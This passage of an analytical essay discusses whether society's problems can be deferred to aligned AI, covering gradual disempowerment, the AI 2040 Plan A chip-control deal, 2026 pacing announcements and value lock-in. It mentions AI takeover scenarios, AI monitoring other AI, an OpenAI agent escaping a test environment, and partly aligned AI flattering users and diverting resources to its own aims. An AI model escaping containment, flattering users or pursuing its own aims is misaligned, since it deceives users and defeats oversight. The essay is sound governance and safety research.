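Krueger objects that asking for advice takes too long. If a company's AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, the company would not survive if it waited hours or weeks for real people to make an informed decision. Leaders who refused to run their organisations in a dangerous way would struggle to keep their positions. Those who kept them would feel powerful while handing over more and more control.

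Krueger imagines two teams, each made up of people and AI. Every week the people decide whether to stay in charge, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI the same, but adds that its people must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in charge.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and changed the example to two competing companies, where company B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind company A to three months ahead. If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, run the whole company, and let the humans decide how to use what it gains. Keeping humans in charge in this sense takes almost no time, so B loses barely any power. Even if the winner takes everything, B has nearly a 50%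 chance of winning.

If researchers haven't solved alignment, Greenblatt supposes that B stops for a month to work on it and has a 50% chance of success. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

or about 17%, a third of what it was before. But Greenblatt attributes that loss to the failure to align AI, not to gradual disempowerment.

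He and Krueger disagree about whether being careful sets a company back once or keeps slowing its growth. Suppose two companies start out the same size. If the careful one loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it will always be 90% as large. If it grows by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10%, it will be 40% as large after a century and about 1% as large after five centuries.

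Krueger gives reasons to expect the alignment problem to recur with each new generation of AI. Even an aligned AI might offer to build a successor that would let its users beat their rivals but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Krueger thinks people would accept. After ten such gambles, the chance that every successor was aligned would be only about 35%. Checking whether an AI is aligned is also expensive, so a company that skipped the checks would gain an advantage even if its AI turned out to be fine. Greenblatt's example assumes that these problems are over. It is a strong reply to the claim that keeping humans in charge is inherently slow, but a weaker one if every new generation of AI needs expensive checks.

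### If alignment only improves by degrees

A sympathetic reader of Kulveit's work doubts that a day will come when researchers have solved alignment and can hand society's remaining problems to AI. On this reading, alignment will improve gradually through trial and error, and people will have to stay involved for decades at least. AI could seem perfectly aligned on every available test and still have faults that emerge only over much longer periods.

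AI might also lack the abilities needed to solve social problems. Companies build the abilities that customers pay for, so they could produce AI that is superhuman at most work but still poor at fixing slow social failures, which offer few examples to learn from. That possibility would weaken one argument for deferring, which is that if an artificial general intelligence can't solve society's problems, people can't either, so there is no point in working on them now.

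Another commenter replied that AI could improve gradually and still go from roughly aligned to very well aligned in a few months or years. This weakens the claim that humans must stay involved for decades, but it doesn't address faults that take decades to show up, because faster research can't produce a record of how a society fares over fifty years.

### What happened to the kings

Greenblatt's most general answer is that failures like these move power from some humans to others. Corruption and coercion make the world poorer and less fair, but he sees no reason why they would leave no human in control. He thinks whoever keeps control could feed everyone else cheaply, since feeding the whole world costs about 1% of its output today. He doesn't think this should reassure the typical person, and it is a weak defence of deferring social problems.

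Duvenaud and Kulveit use monarchy to argue that even the people at the top might lose control. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud asked how kings who began with absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. Commenting on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century. The monarch once had considerable influence over what they collected and could spend the money, but now has almost no say in either, although officials still act in his name. Presidents and company owners might likewise remain formally in charge of AI systems but have little control over them.

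A commenter objected that kings didn't give up their power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II defied it again and was overthrown. The American colonies won their independence in a war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully only after seeing what resistance led to. To the commenter, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others surrendering, which sounds much more like an ordinary AI takeover.

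The same commenter thought culture was a better parallel. The best writers were mostly commoners, and kings and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to believe that the people should have more power. Similarly, AI systems that produce most of what people read could persuade them to hand power to AI. But Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because nobody on its own side was as witty. With AI, even a small group could produce material about as engaging as anyone else's, so people who wanted to hear the case for human control could find it.

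The analogy to kings shows that a person can keep a title after losing the power behind it. It is less useful for predicting how aligned AI would change society. Kings lost their power to other humans, which fits Greenblatt's view. They lost it partly because they depended on people who could refuse to obey them, whereas a ruler with an obedient AI army would not need those people's cooperation.

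### Davidson's strongest version

Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* found it too abstract and asked for a concrete story in which each step was plausible. Davidson tried to supply one in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

In the story, about 20 companies build frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular markets. The United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East all have their own systems. The AI is only partly aligned, and anyone who refuses to use it falls behind.

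People adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are already doing. They decide that it's fine for AI to spend part of the economy on its own projects, even pointless ones, and that what happens in twenty years is not their concern. Some come to welcome AI as humanity's successor. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about a similar shift, in which people start to think it irresponsible to spend resources on a "legacy human" when the same resources could support perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

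Most users prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Because it is accurate wherever they can check it, they trust it about the future as well. A few companies sell more truthful AI, but other people deny that it is more truthful and ignore careful studies showing that it is. People who want the truth also tend to start fewer AI companies because they disapprove of the business, and those who do start one gradually change their minds about it.

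The leaders don't stop this, because there are hundreds of them and they aren't going to die. Some refuse to deal with rivals they consider wicked. The leaders' AI systems also can't verify one another's promises. An American system would have to inspect a Chinese system's code and training data to trust it, but China won't allow that until it can trust the American system, and neither country will go first. In the end, people can compete only by using superintelligent AI that spends more than 99% of what it controls on its own aims and gives its users the rest.

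This story is about partly aligned AI, so it doesn't show that aligned AI would fail. In Davidson's version with alignment solved, companies sell flattering AI instead of truthful AI. The few people who still find honest advice could use AI to protect their share of the world's wealth. But if humanity voted on how to use the stars, these people would lose, because the majority would make the whole decision.

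Davidson found both versions coherent but neither very likely. One reason is that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and people in this future may live very long lives. One *Gradual Disempowerment* author replied that older people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone.

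## The case for delaying the handoff

The argument for putting alignment first assumes that superintelligence will arrive before people can work properly on everything, so they have to choose. A fourth camp would slow AI development to give people more time. It would also avoid irreversible steps and leave the biggest decisions to people who have thought for longer and have better help. This approach still defers problems and relies on AI for some of that help, but people would do much of the thinking before AI systems became powerful enough to take over.

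### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity approach its future in three stages. First, it would bring the risk of extinction and permanent collapse down to a low level and keep it there. Second, people would work out what kind of future is worth aiming for, in a period Ord called the *long reflection*. Third, they would build that future. Ord thought people would need enough confidence in the general direction before each irreversible step, but wouldn't need to finish ethics first.

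Delaying the handoff would sacrifice little on a cosmic scale. Because the universe is expanding, roughly one five-billionth of the galaxies that humans could ever reach moves out of range each year, so taking a thousand years to think would lose about one part in five million. A bad decision about what to do with those galaxies could waste far more.

MacAskill took up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and acknowledged that a society that wants to keep its options open has to stop anyone from closing them, which may mean making some rules and institutions very hard to change. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that holding everyone back for so long would require something close to a world government. Rival companies and armies would also have to wait, and getting them to do so is more a diplomatic and technical problem than a philosophical one.

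### A deal between the United States and China

*AI 2040 Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, is probably the most detailed attempt at that problem. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions. Other countries behave as the authors think they really would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. The two governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

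Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works by controlling computer chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments can keep track of new ones. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. They would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could check what the other was doing.

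In the scenario, this would account for an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the rest and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, by the scenario's calculations. The monitoring equipment needs another year or two of development. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

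The two governments would then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. Such AI could do a great deal of alignment research, and people could probably still contain it. The data centres running it would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor its work and report anything suspicious to people. If alignment was still unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

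Around 2040, once people were very confident that the AI systems were aligned, they would give the systems control of things like nuclear weapons. An AI could then refuse to help a leader who attempted a coup, while human governments went on making ordinary policy. This would be a trust handoff with only a limited decision handoff. People would still have to decide whether to trust AI with enough power to take over, but they would have had an extra decade to prepare. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers would solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He finds it plausible that they would need only a few years if they had the help of a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

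### Spreading power and keeping a way back

Kokotajlo thinks the world would be much better off if AI companies automated everyone else's jobs first and their own last. The companies are doing the opposite, and he fears the result will be a few armies of artificial geniuses that answer to a few chief executives, or to one president.

Plan A would therefore require companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, including the values they give them. Conversations with customers would stay private. Publication would let other companies and countries catch up, and AI systems would become ordinary products with something like a list of ingredients. It would also make it harder to hide secret loyalties in military AI systems, as *total research transparency would be nice* points out. But the same essay says this level of transparency would be very hard to achieve. Governments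 would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

The scenario also includes a version of the citizens' share, a "citizen's dividend" tied to the supply of computing power. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Countries limit their growth to one doubling a year, partly so that none gets far ahead of the others. If one economy grew by 150% a year and another of the same initial size grew by 100%, the first would be nine times as large as the second after ten years. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth.

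Plan A would also create a new danger, because the world would go on making chips during the pause. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* shows that the importance of this danger depends on how high the risk would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could add little to the risk, but a failed deal could greatly increase a risk that was only 10% because a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast explosion.

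The proposed remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. If the deal broke down, the new data centres would be destroyed, returning both countries to roughly where they had started. Each country would have to leave its data centres open to attack by the other. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz couldn't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of them in Canada on the grounds that the United States could easily attack them there. Mowshowitz didn't think this was an especially hard part of the problem, as long as the economics worked out.

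Destroying data centres also wouldn't erase what researchers had learned. Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better training methods, but it requires companies to publish their research. If the deal collapsed, anyone who had read that research would still know about some of the progress made during the pause.

### Temporary and conditional agreements

Governments could postpone particular decisions without a deal on this scale, for example through the proposed moratorium on missions and claims beyond the Solar System. The moratorium would have to start before the first launch because, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes, nobody could effectively punish a violation in another star system. But it would not prevent a land grab inside the Solar System, which Forethought fears could make a temporary lead permanent.

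Other agreements could take effect only when a specified event occurs, as the Windfall Clause does. Governments could agree now that once AI passes a stated threshold, they will stop training more capable models, or meet and negotiate. This might appeal to people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, because if they are right, AI will never reach the threshold and they will give up almost nothing by agreeing.

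It is hard to tell when the threshold has been reached. Suppose a treaty took effect once AI development was running at twice its historical speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Given that range, governments could claim that the treaty had or hadn't taken effect, depending on which they wanted. Negotiators would need to agree in advance on a measure and on who will apply it.

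### The steps of November 2026

The same METR estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. On November 10, its forecasters all said in an update that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

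Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of progress speeding up this much by November, and they don't yet know why it was wrong. Using several methods, they now forecast that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. In Plan A's scenario, the new policy only begins in 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI. If the forecast is right, the superhuman researcher will arrive before the deal that was meant to slow its development.

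AI companies had already begun to talk about slowing down. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies joined a call to pace development. One signatory from OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's head, Amodei, also called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

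Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. These judgments are compatible because six weeks is a large part of a three-month lead, but Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so it has much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

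A rule that applied to every new model would do more. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland calculates that if this waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. If it continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

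Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up in the announced delay. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another replied to the sceptics that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer.

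OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and loosen them as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

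Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. In September, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment. In response, the company halted the training and testing of its strongest models for a time, which it says put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. That disadvantage is a good argument for a common rule, but also a reason to doubt that companies will keep to a voluntary one.

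In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against leaving the decision to the companies at all. Amodei has compared independent evaluators at Anthropic to bank regulators, but banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

### Whether rivals would comply

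Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project thinks China might well agree, because its leaders have similar worries about losing control and an enforced tie would suit a country that is behind. American leaders might refuse because their country is ahead. Kokotajlo answers that winning a race to superintelligence is far more dangerous than winning a nuclear arms race. A country's missiles are extremely unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions, and that it would be very useful for seizing power.

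Lifland would have American companies pause their research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they were serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also accepts that domestic rules may have to come before an international deal, reversing the order in Plan A. Kokotajlo expects an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

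Controlling chips may not be enough if someone finds a way to build superintelligence with very few of them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore wanted to restrict who may learn about new methods, with Chinese and American officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would happen once both governments had such a method. Each could run it secretly, and neither could be sure the other wasn't. Kokotajlo added that restricting researchers' speech would make the risks harder for the public to judge. He was still open to tougher rules if governments were willing to adopt them and could limit that harm.

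### What delay costs

During a delay, people would die waiting for treatments that faster AI progress might have brought. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, and could still bring cures for cancer by 2035.

The deal also becomes more fragile with time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A longer delay would give secret projects using hidden chips more time to make progress. Better technology might eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a computer of the size a university might own, and stopping that could require what Astral Codex Ten calls "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics,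 which aligned AI might help prevent. Ord's long reflection could take centuries because the galaxies will still be there afterward, but a treaty might not last that long. These considerations suggest a delay of decades at most.

Others think even Plan A is too fast. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, because he thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He hopes attempting Plan A would produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to switch to a full shutdown. Kokotajlo concedes that a shutdown might be better than Plan A. He thinks something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening and that, if it does, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%.

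### Who would run the pause

Whoever supervised nearly all the world's AI chips would gain a great deal of power. Plan A tries to limit this power by having each country regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and by making research public. Mowshowitz accepts that the restrictions would have real drawbacks but objects to calling them authoritarian.

Public research would let people see what the two governments were doing, but would not give them a vote on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing monitoring and mutual threats in detail but including no procedure for making decisions. Someone has to decide when to raise the ceiling and when the AI is safe enough for a handoff. Other countries would receive data centres and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". I think this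 is the most serious gap in the plan, because a government that gained from the pause could always say the AI wasn't ready yet.

The authors' best reply is that without a deal, the same decisions might fall to a few chief executives or one president, with less time and less public information. But spreading AI widely doesn't by itself make the result fair. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that Plan A ends by turning the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights in space, so that some people could buy up other people's galaxies. Its author would still be grateful for that future and ranks it above at least 95% of the outcomes they expect.

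## Whether early arrangements could become permanent

A country that enters the handoff without a law giving citizens a share of AI income can still pass one afterwards, unless someone can prevent it. People who would leave the law to aligned AI expect that choice to stay open. History gives some support to this expectation, since nearly every empire, constitution and ruling class has eventually changed or fallen. But a few researchers argue that advanced AI could remove most of the causes of those changes.

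### Lock-in and path dependence

In *The Precipice*, Ord described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman find this hard to apply because the answer depends on who would make the change. For example, an AI built to dislike some reform could carry it out at any time but never will. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they instead define a feature of the world as locked in once most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run have become very unlikely. This definition covers human extinction but also, awkwardly, a wise society that has thought everything through and probably won't change its mind.

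MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and concludes that there is no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence. For example, if the United States rather than China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, its government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country came to dominate could still affect how good the distant future is. MacAskill guesses, without a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover.

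Even if a later parliament can pass the law on the citizens' share, the owners of AI may by then have had ten years to buy land and newspapers, and the law may be weaker as a result. Passing it early is therefore useful even without lock-in, but far more valuable if the owners could otherwise block it permanently.

### Why regimes have fallen

Finnveden and colleagues list several reasons why governments haven't lasted. Other countries invade, or their prosperity makes a regime's supporters lose faith in it. Leaders age and die. New technology favours new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Soldiers and officials rebel, or stand aside while others do.

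Advanced AI could weaken the forces that have ended past regimes. Machines built to obey wouldn't mutiny, and AI systems don't die of old age. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Once people and AI had invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology would stop upsetting the existing order.

Removing only one of the causes that end dictators' rule may extend it only a little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But the effect could be much larger if AI removed several causes together. Suppose that each year a dictator has a 10% chance of being overthrown and a 3% chance of dying of old age. He would last about eight years on average. He would last ten years without ageing, 33 without rebellions, and indefinitely without either. Sandberg's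 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much longer a ruler with an obedient AI army would stay in power if he didn't age.

A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, thinks a simpler argument gives most of the reason to expect values and institutions to last. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions. Those changes will slow after an intelligence explosion and the settlement of space, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This is plausible, but it implies that society settles after the upheaval, so a law passed today would first have to survive the fastest period of change in history.

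### How an institution could keep its goals

Judges argue about how a constitution applies to cases its writers never foresaw. With AI, the writers could also leave behind a system to decide those cases. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an AI that spends a long time learning what an institution is for and discussing difficult cases with its founders. The institution would then store the AI and restart it whenever it needed a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

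Keeping the stored AI intact is easy, because computers can compare copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage at a given point in the data, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. A meteor or a war could damage many copies at once, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

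Keeping a working AI loyal is harder. An AI that runs a police force must keep learning, and this might change its goals. The institution could regularly reset such systems to a version it had already tested. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. It could also use AI supervisors with less exposure to the troublesome material to check the systems with more. If some argument kept turning the copies against their founders' aims, a sufficiently cautious institution could ban the argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

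Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage than about loyalty. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for trillions of years if it doesn't meet aliens, but they don't argue that anyone will probably do this.

A regime that planned to use AI to make its rule permanent would need the AI to be aligned. Human-level systems would be good enough, and a regime with no serious rivals could check them with slow and expensive methods. This complicates the case for solving alignment first, because the research that would make AI a trustworthy helper with social problems would also give a ruler the means to prevent anyone from solving them.

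### What could happen before the handoff

MacAskill describes several ways in which early choices could have lasting effects, and they would not all become possible at the same time.

The most durable early arrangement is an institution that AI enforces. A dominant government could train an AI to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police or make their machines obey the constitution, and regularly check the AI's successors against the original. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's military AI was built to do. Neither arrangement could come before a trust handoff, because an AI in control of the army could take over if it chose. But if either were part of the handoff, the terms on which people first give AI that power might become permanent, and aligned AI would have had little time to advise on them.

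Concentration of power could come earlier, because a group could seize a country with AI's help without needing immortality or spaceships. The future would not be completely settled, since a dictator might later give up power or have a change of heart. But a dictator never has to listen to opposing views, and MacAskill thinks a person who ends up ruling the world is unusually likely to be a sadist or a psychopath.

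Companies have already begun to design new beings, in a limited sense, by choosing what values to train into their AI systems. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could then fill a country with citizens who sincerely loved the regime, and wouldn't need to spy on them. Even a democracy might do something similar by accident. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that designed its successors to share its views could end that progress.

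Very long lives and direct control over one's own mind would probably come later, since both depend on advanced technology. With that control, a religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt. MacAskill also imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. This could happen before medicine cures ageing.

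Space settlement might begin soon after the intelligence explosion. MacAskill calculates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first can keep them. Auctioning them would avoid a scramble but favour whoever was richest at the time.

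### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need the technology to rule forever at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has that technology, and he thinks a regime may already be able to reach it.

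Some arithmetic shows how much difference this could make. A regime with a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, and will certainly fall eventually. Suppose it instead uses its time in power to make itself safer, so that the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls smoothly, halving every decade. The risks then add up to a finite total:

0.01 × 10 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.144

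The regime's chance of never collapsing is e^−0.144, or about 87%. (If the risk instead stays at 1% for a full decade and then halves each decade, the chance is about 82%.) This fits MacAskill's description. With the smooth decline, the regime has a 93% chance of surviving the first ten years, a 95% chance of surviving the next twenty, and a 98% chance of surviving the forty after that. Half of the total risk falls in the first decade, so that is when opponents would have to act.

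Longer and longer terms aren't enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the regime always has a 95% chance of surviving a term. It will eventually fall, but it has a 60% chance of surviving ten terms, which last about 10,000 years, and a 36% chance of surviving twenty, which last about 10 million. People waiting for a share of AI income would probably not live to see it fall.

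The result depends much more on whether the risk can keep declining. If war with a rival, for example, kept the risk from dropping below 0.1% a year, the regime would have an even chance of falling within about 600 years.

The same process could help people who want to keep the future open. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI might pause for one month, find that it needs longer, and extend the pause. A month is much easier to agree to than a century, and people would decide on each extension with better AI advice than they had before. Similarly, he proposes a one-month convention to write a world constitution, perhaps starting with a temporary constitution that lasts a year.

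A pause, the more hopeful arrangement, looks harder to sustain than a regime's rule. Extending a pause gives a country's rivals time to catch up, which gives its own leaders a growing reason to end it. A regime, by contrast, becomes better at defeating its opponents the longer it rules.

### Hanson's objections

Some people who believe in lock-in have found the argument for it thin. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, wrote in *Weak point in “Most important century”: Lock-in* (2021) that his main discussion of the subject was "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion linked to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

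Hanson doubts that long life produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that companies, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots".

An institution run by AI could partly prevent its values from drifting by resetting its AI systems every day, which would be close to a company replacing its staff with its founders. Rot is harder to dismiss. Old programs often stop working because the computers and programs around them have changed, even though their own code hasn't. Similarly, an AI with perfectly preserved values might have no good way to apply them to a world the institution's founders wouldn't recognise. The institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but only if it had no rivals.

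Hanson's second objection is that somebody would first have to take over the world. Otherwise, many immortal beings could go on competing. The only route he sees in MacAskill's book is a single AI that very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, which he has long thought unlikely. MacAskill later offered other routes. A country with a small lead at the start of an intelligence explosion might end up with a decisive one, and several powers could keep their shares of the world indefinitely if defence were always easier than attack. Neither is certain. Past advantages for defenders, such as those from castles and trenches, were temporary.

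Hanson also thinks some proposed solutions are dangerous, because a central power strong enough to limit competition and give everyone time to reflect could also freeze the values it liked. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. This concern applies to any plan that gives a few governments control over the world's AI chips, including *AI 2040 Plan A*, although that plan would keep more than one regulator to limit the danger.

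Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, questioned the assumption that people can influence AI only at the beginning. He suggested that people might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. He also sees nothing special about AI in this respect, because human descendants would change too. If he is right, there is much less to lose by waiting to address society's other problems. But citizens would benefit from that long period only while their rewards still influenced the systems or their owners.

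### When nothing stays fixed

Raymond Arnold worries about nearly the opposite danger. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he grants the optimists that superintelligent systems are somewhat nice, that defences stop any of them from suddenly taking over, and that the Earth is a protected zone. But he also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority governs the solar system. He guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

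His reason is that digital minds can copy and modify themselves. Some will spend resources on things they care about, such as art, fairness or leaving humans alone. Others will mostly want to spread. Both kinds can grow as long as the solar system has plenty of unused matter. Once that matter runs out, the minds that take from others do best, and humans are vulnerable because they own things and move very slowly. Joe Carlsmith also treats this as the hardest version of the problem in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, where he compares values that favour only growth and consumption to locusts.

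Arnold agrees that superintelligent minds would probably see this coming and could agree to prevent it. They would have to do so while those who cared still had enough power. Suppose that minds bent on expansion start with 1% of all resources and that their share grows relative to everyone else's by 10% each generation. They would hold half of everything after about 48 generations, which would take less than a year if AI systems produced a new generation every week. Meanwhile, each generation of the other minds might care slightly less than the one before and not mind that its successors would care less still, so perhaps none would ever feel a need to intervene.

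One reply is that a patient AI could compete as ruthlessly as the rest and later use the resources it gained for what it values. This would work if the AI could easily make sure that its successors shared its values. If checking their values takes a lot of effort, an AI that doesn't care what its successors want has an advantage. Krueger and Greenblatt disagree about a similar question, whether careful companies fall behind once or keep falling behind.

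Commenters on Arnold's essay raised other doubts. If a region of space can be defended against any attack, humans who lose the competition might still survive, even without access to most of space. AI might also turn out to be aligned without anyone having found a solution that justified confidence in advance. Another commenter asked what someone watching the first steam engines in 1712 could usefully have planned, and thought that any detailed path to a permanently good future would have failed or made things worse. Arnold himself is unsure of his argument and considers its optimistic assumptions unrealistic. He does not aim the argument at people who expect AI to help solve alignment completely and early.

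MacAskill's lock-in and Arnold's kind of competition can't both happen in the same place at the same time, but either could make a deferred problem unsolvable. Under lock-in, people who want to fix the problem lack the power to do so, while under competition, those with power no longer want to fix it. Preventing that competition would take an authority strong enough to restrain every expanding lineage in reach. Arnold admits this is a frightening amount of power, and it could easily lead to lock-in.

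### Beliefs that feed on themselves

Most of this concerns machines that don't exist yet, but researchers have begun to study a smaller process that may already be happening, in which AI models learn opinions from people and repeat them back.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, start with a mathematical model. Each person makes imperfect measurements of some quantity. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and people treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. They count the same evidence twice and become more confident, the AI learns from their confidence, and the cycle repeats. The group ends up certain of a false answer if

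number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

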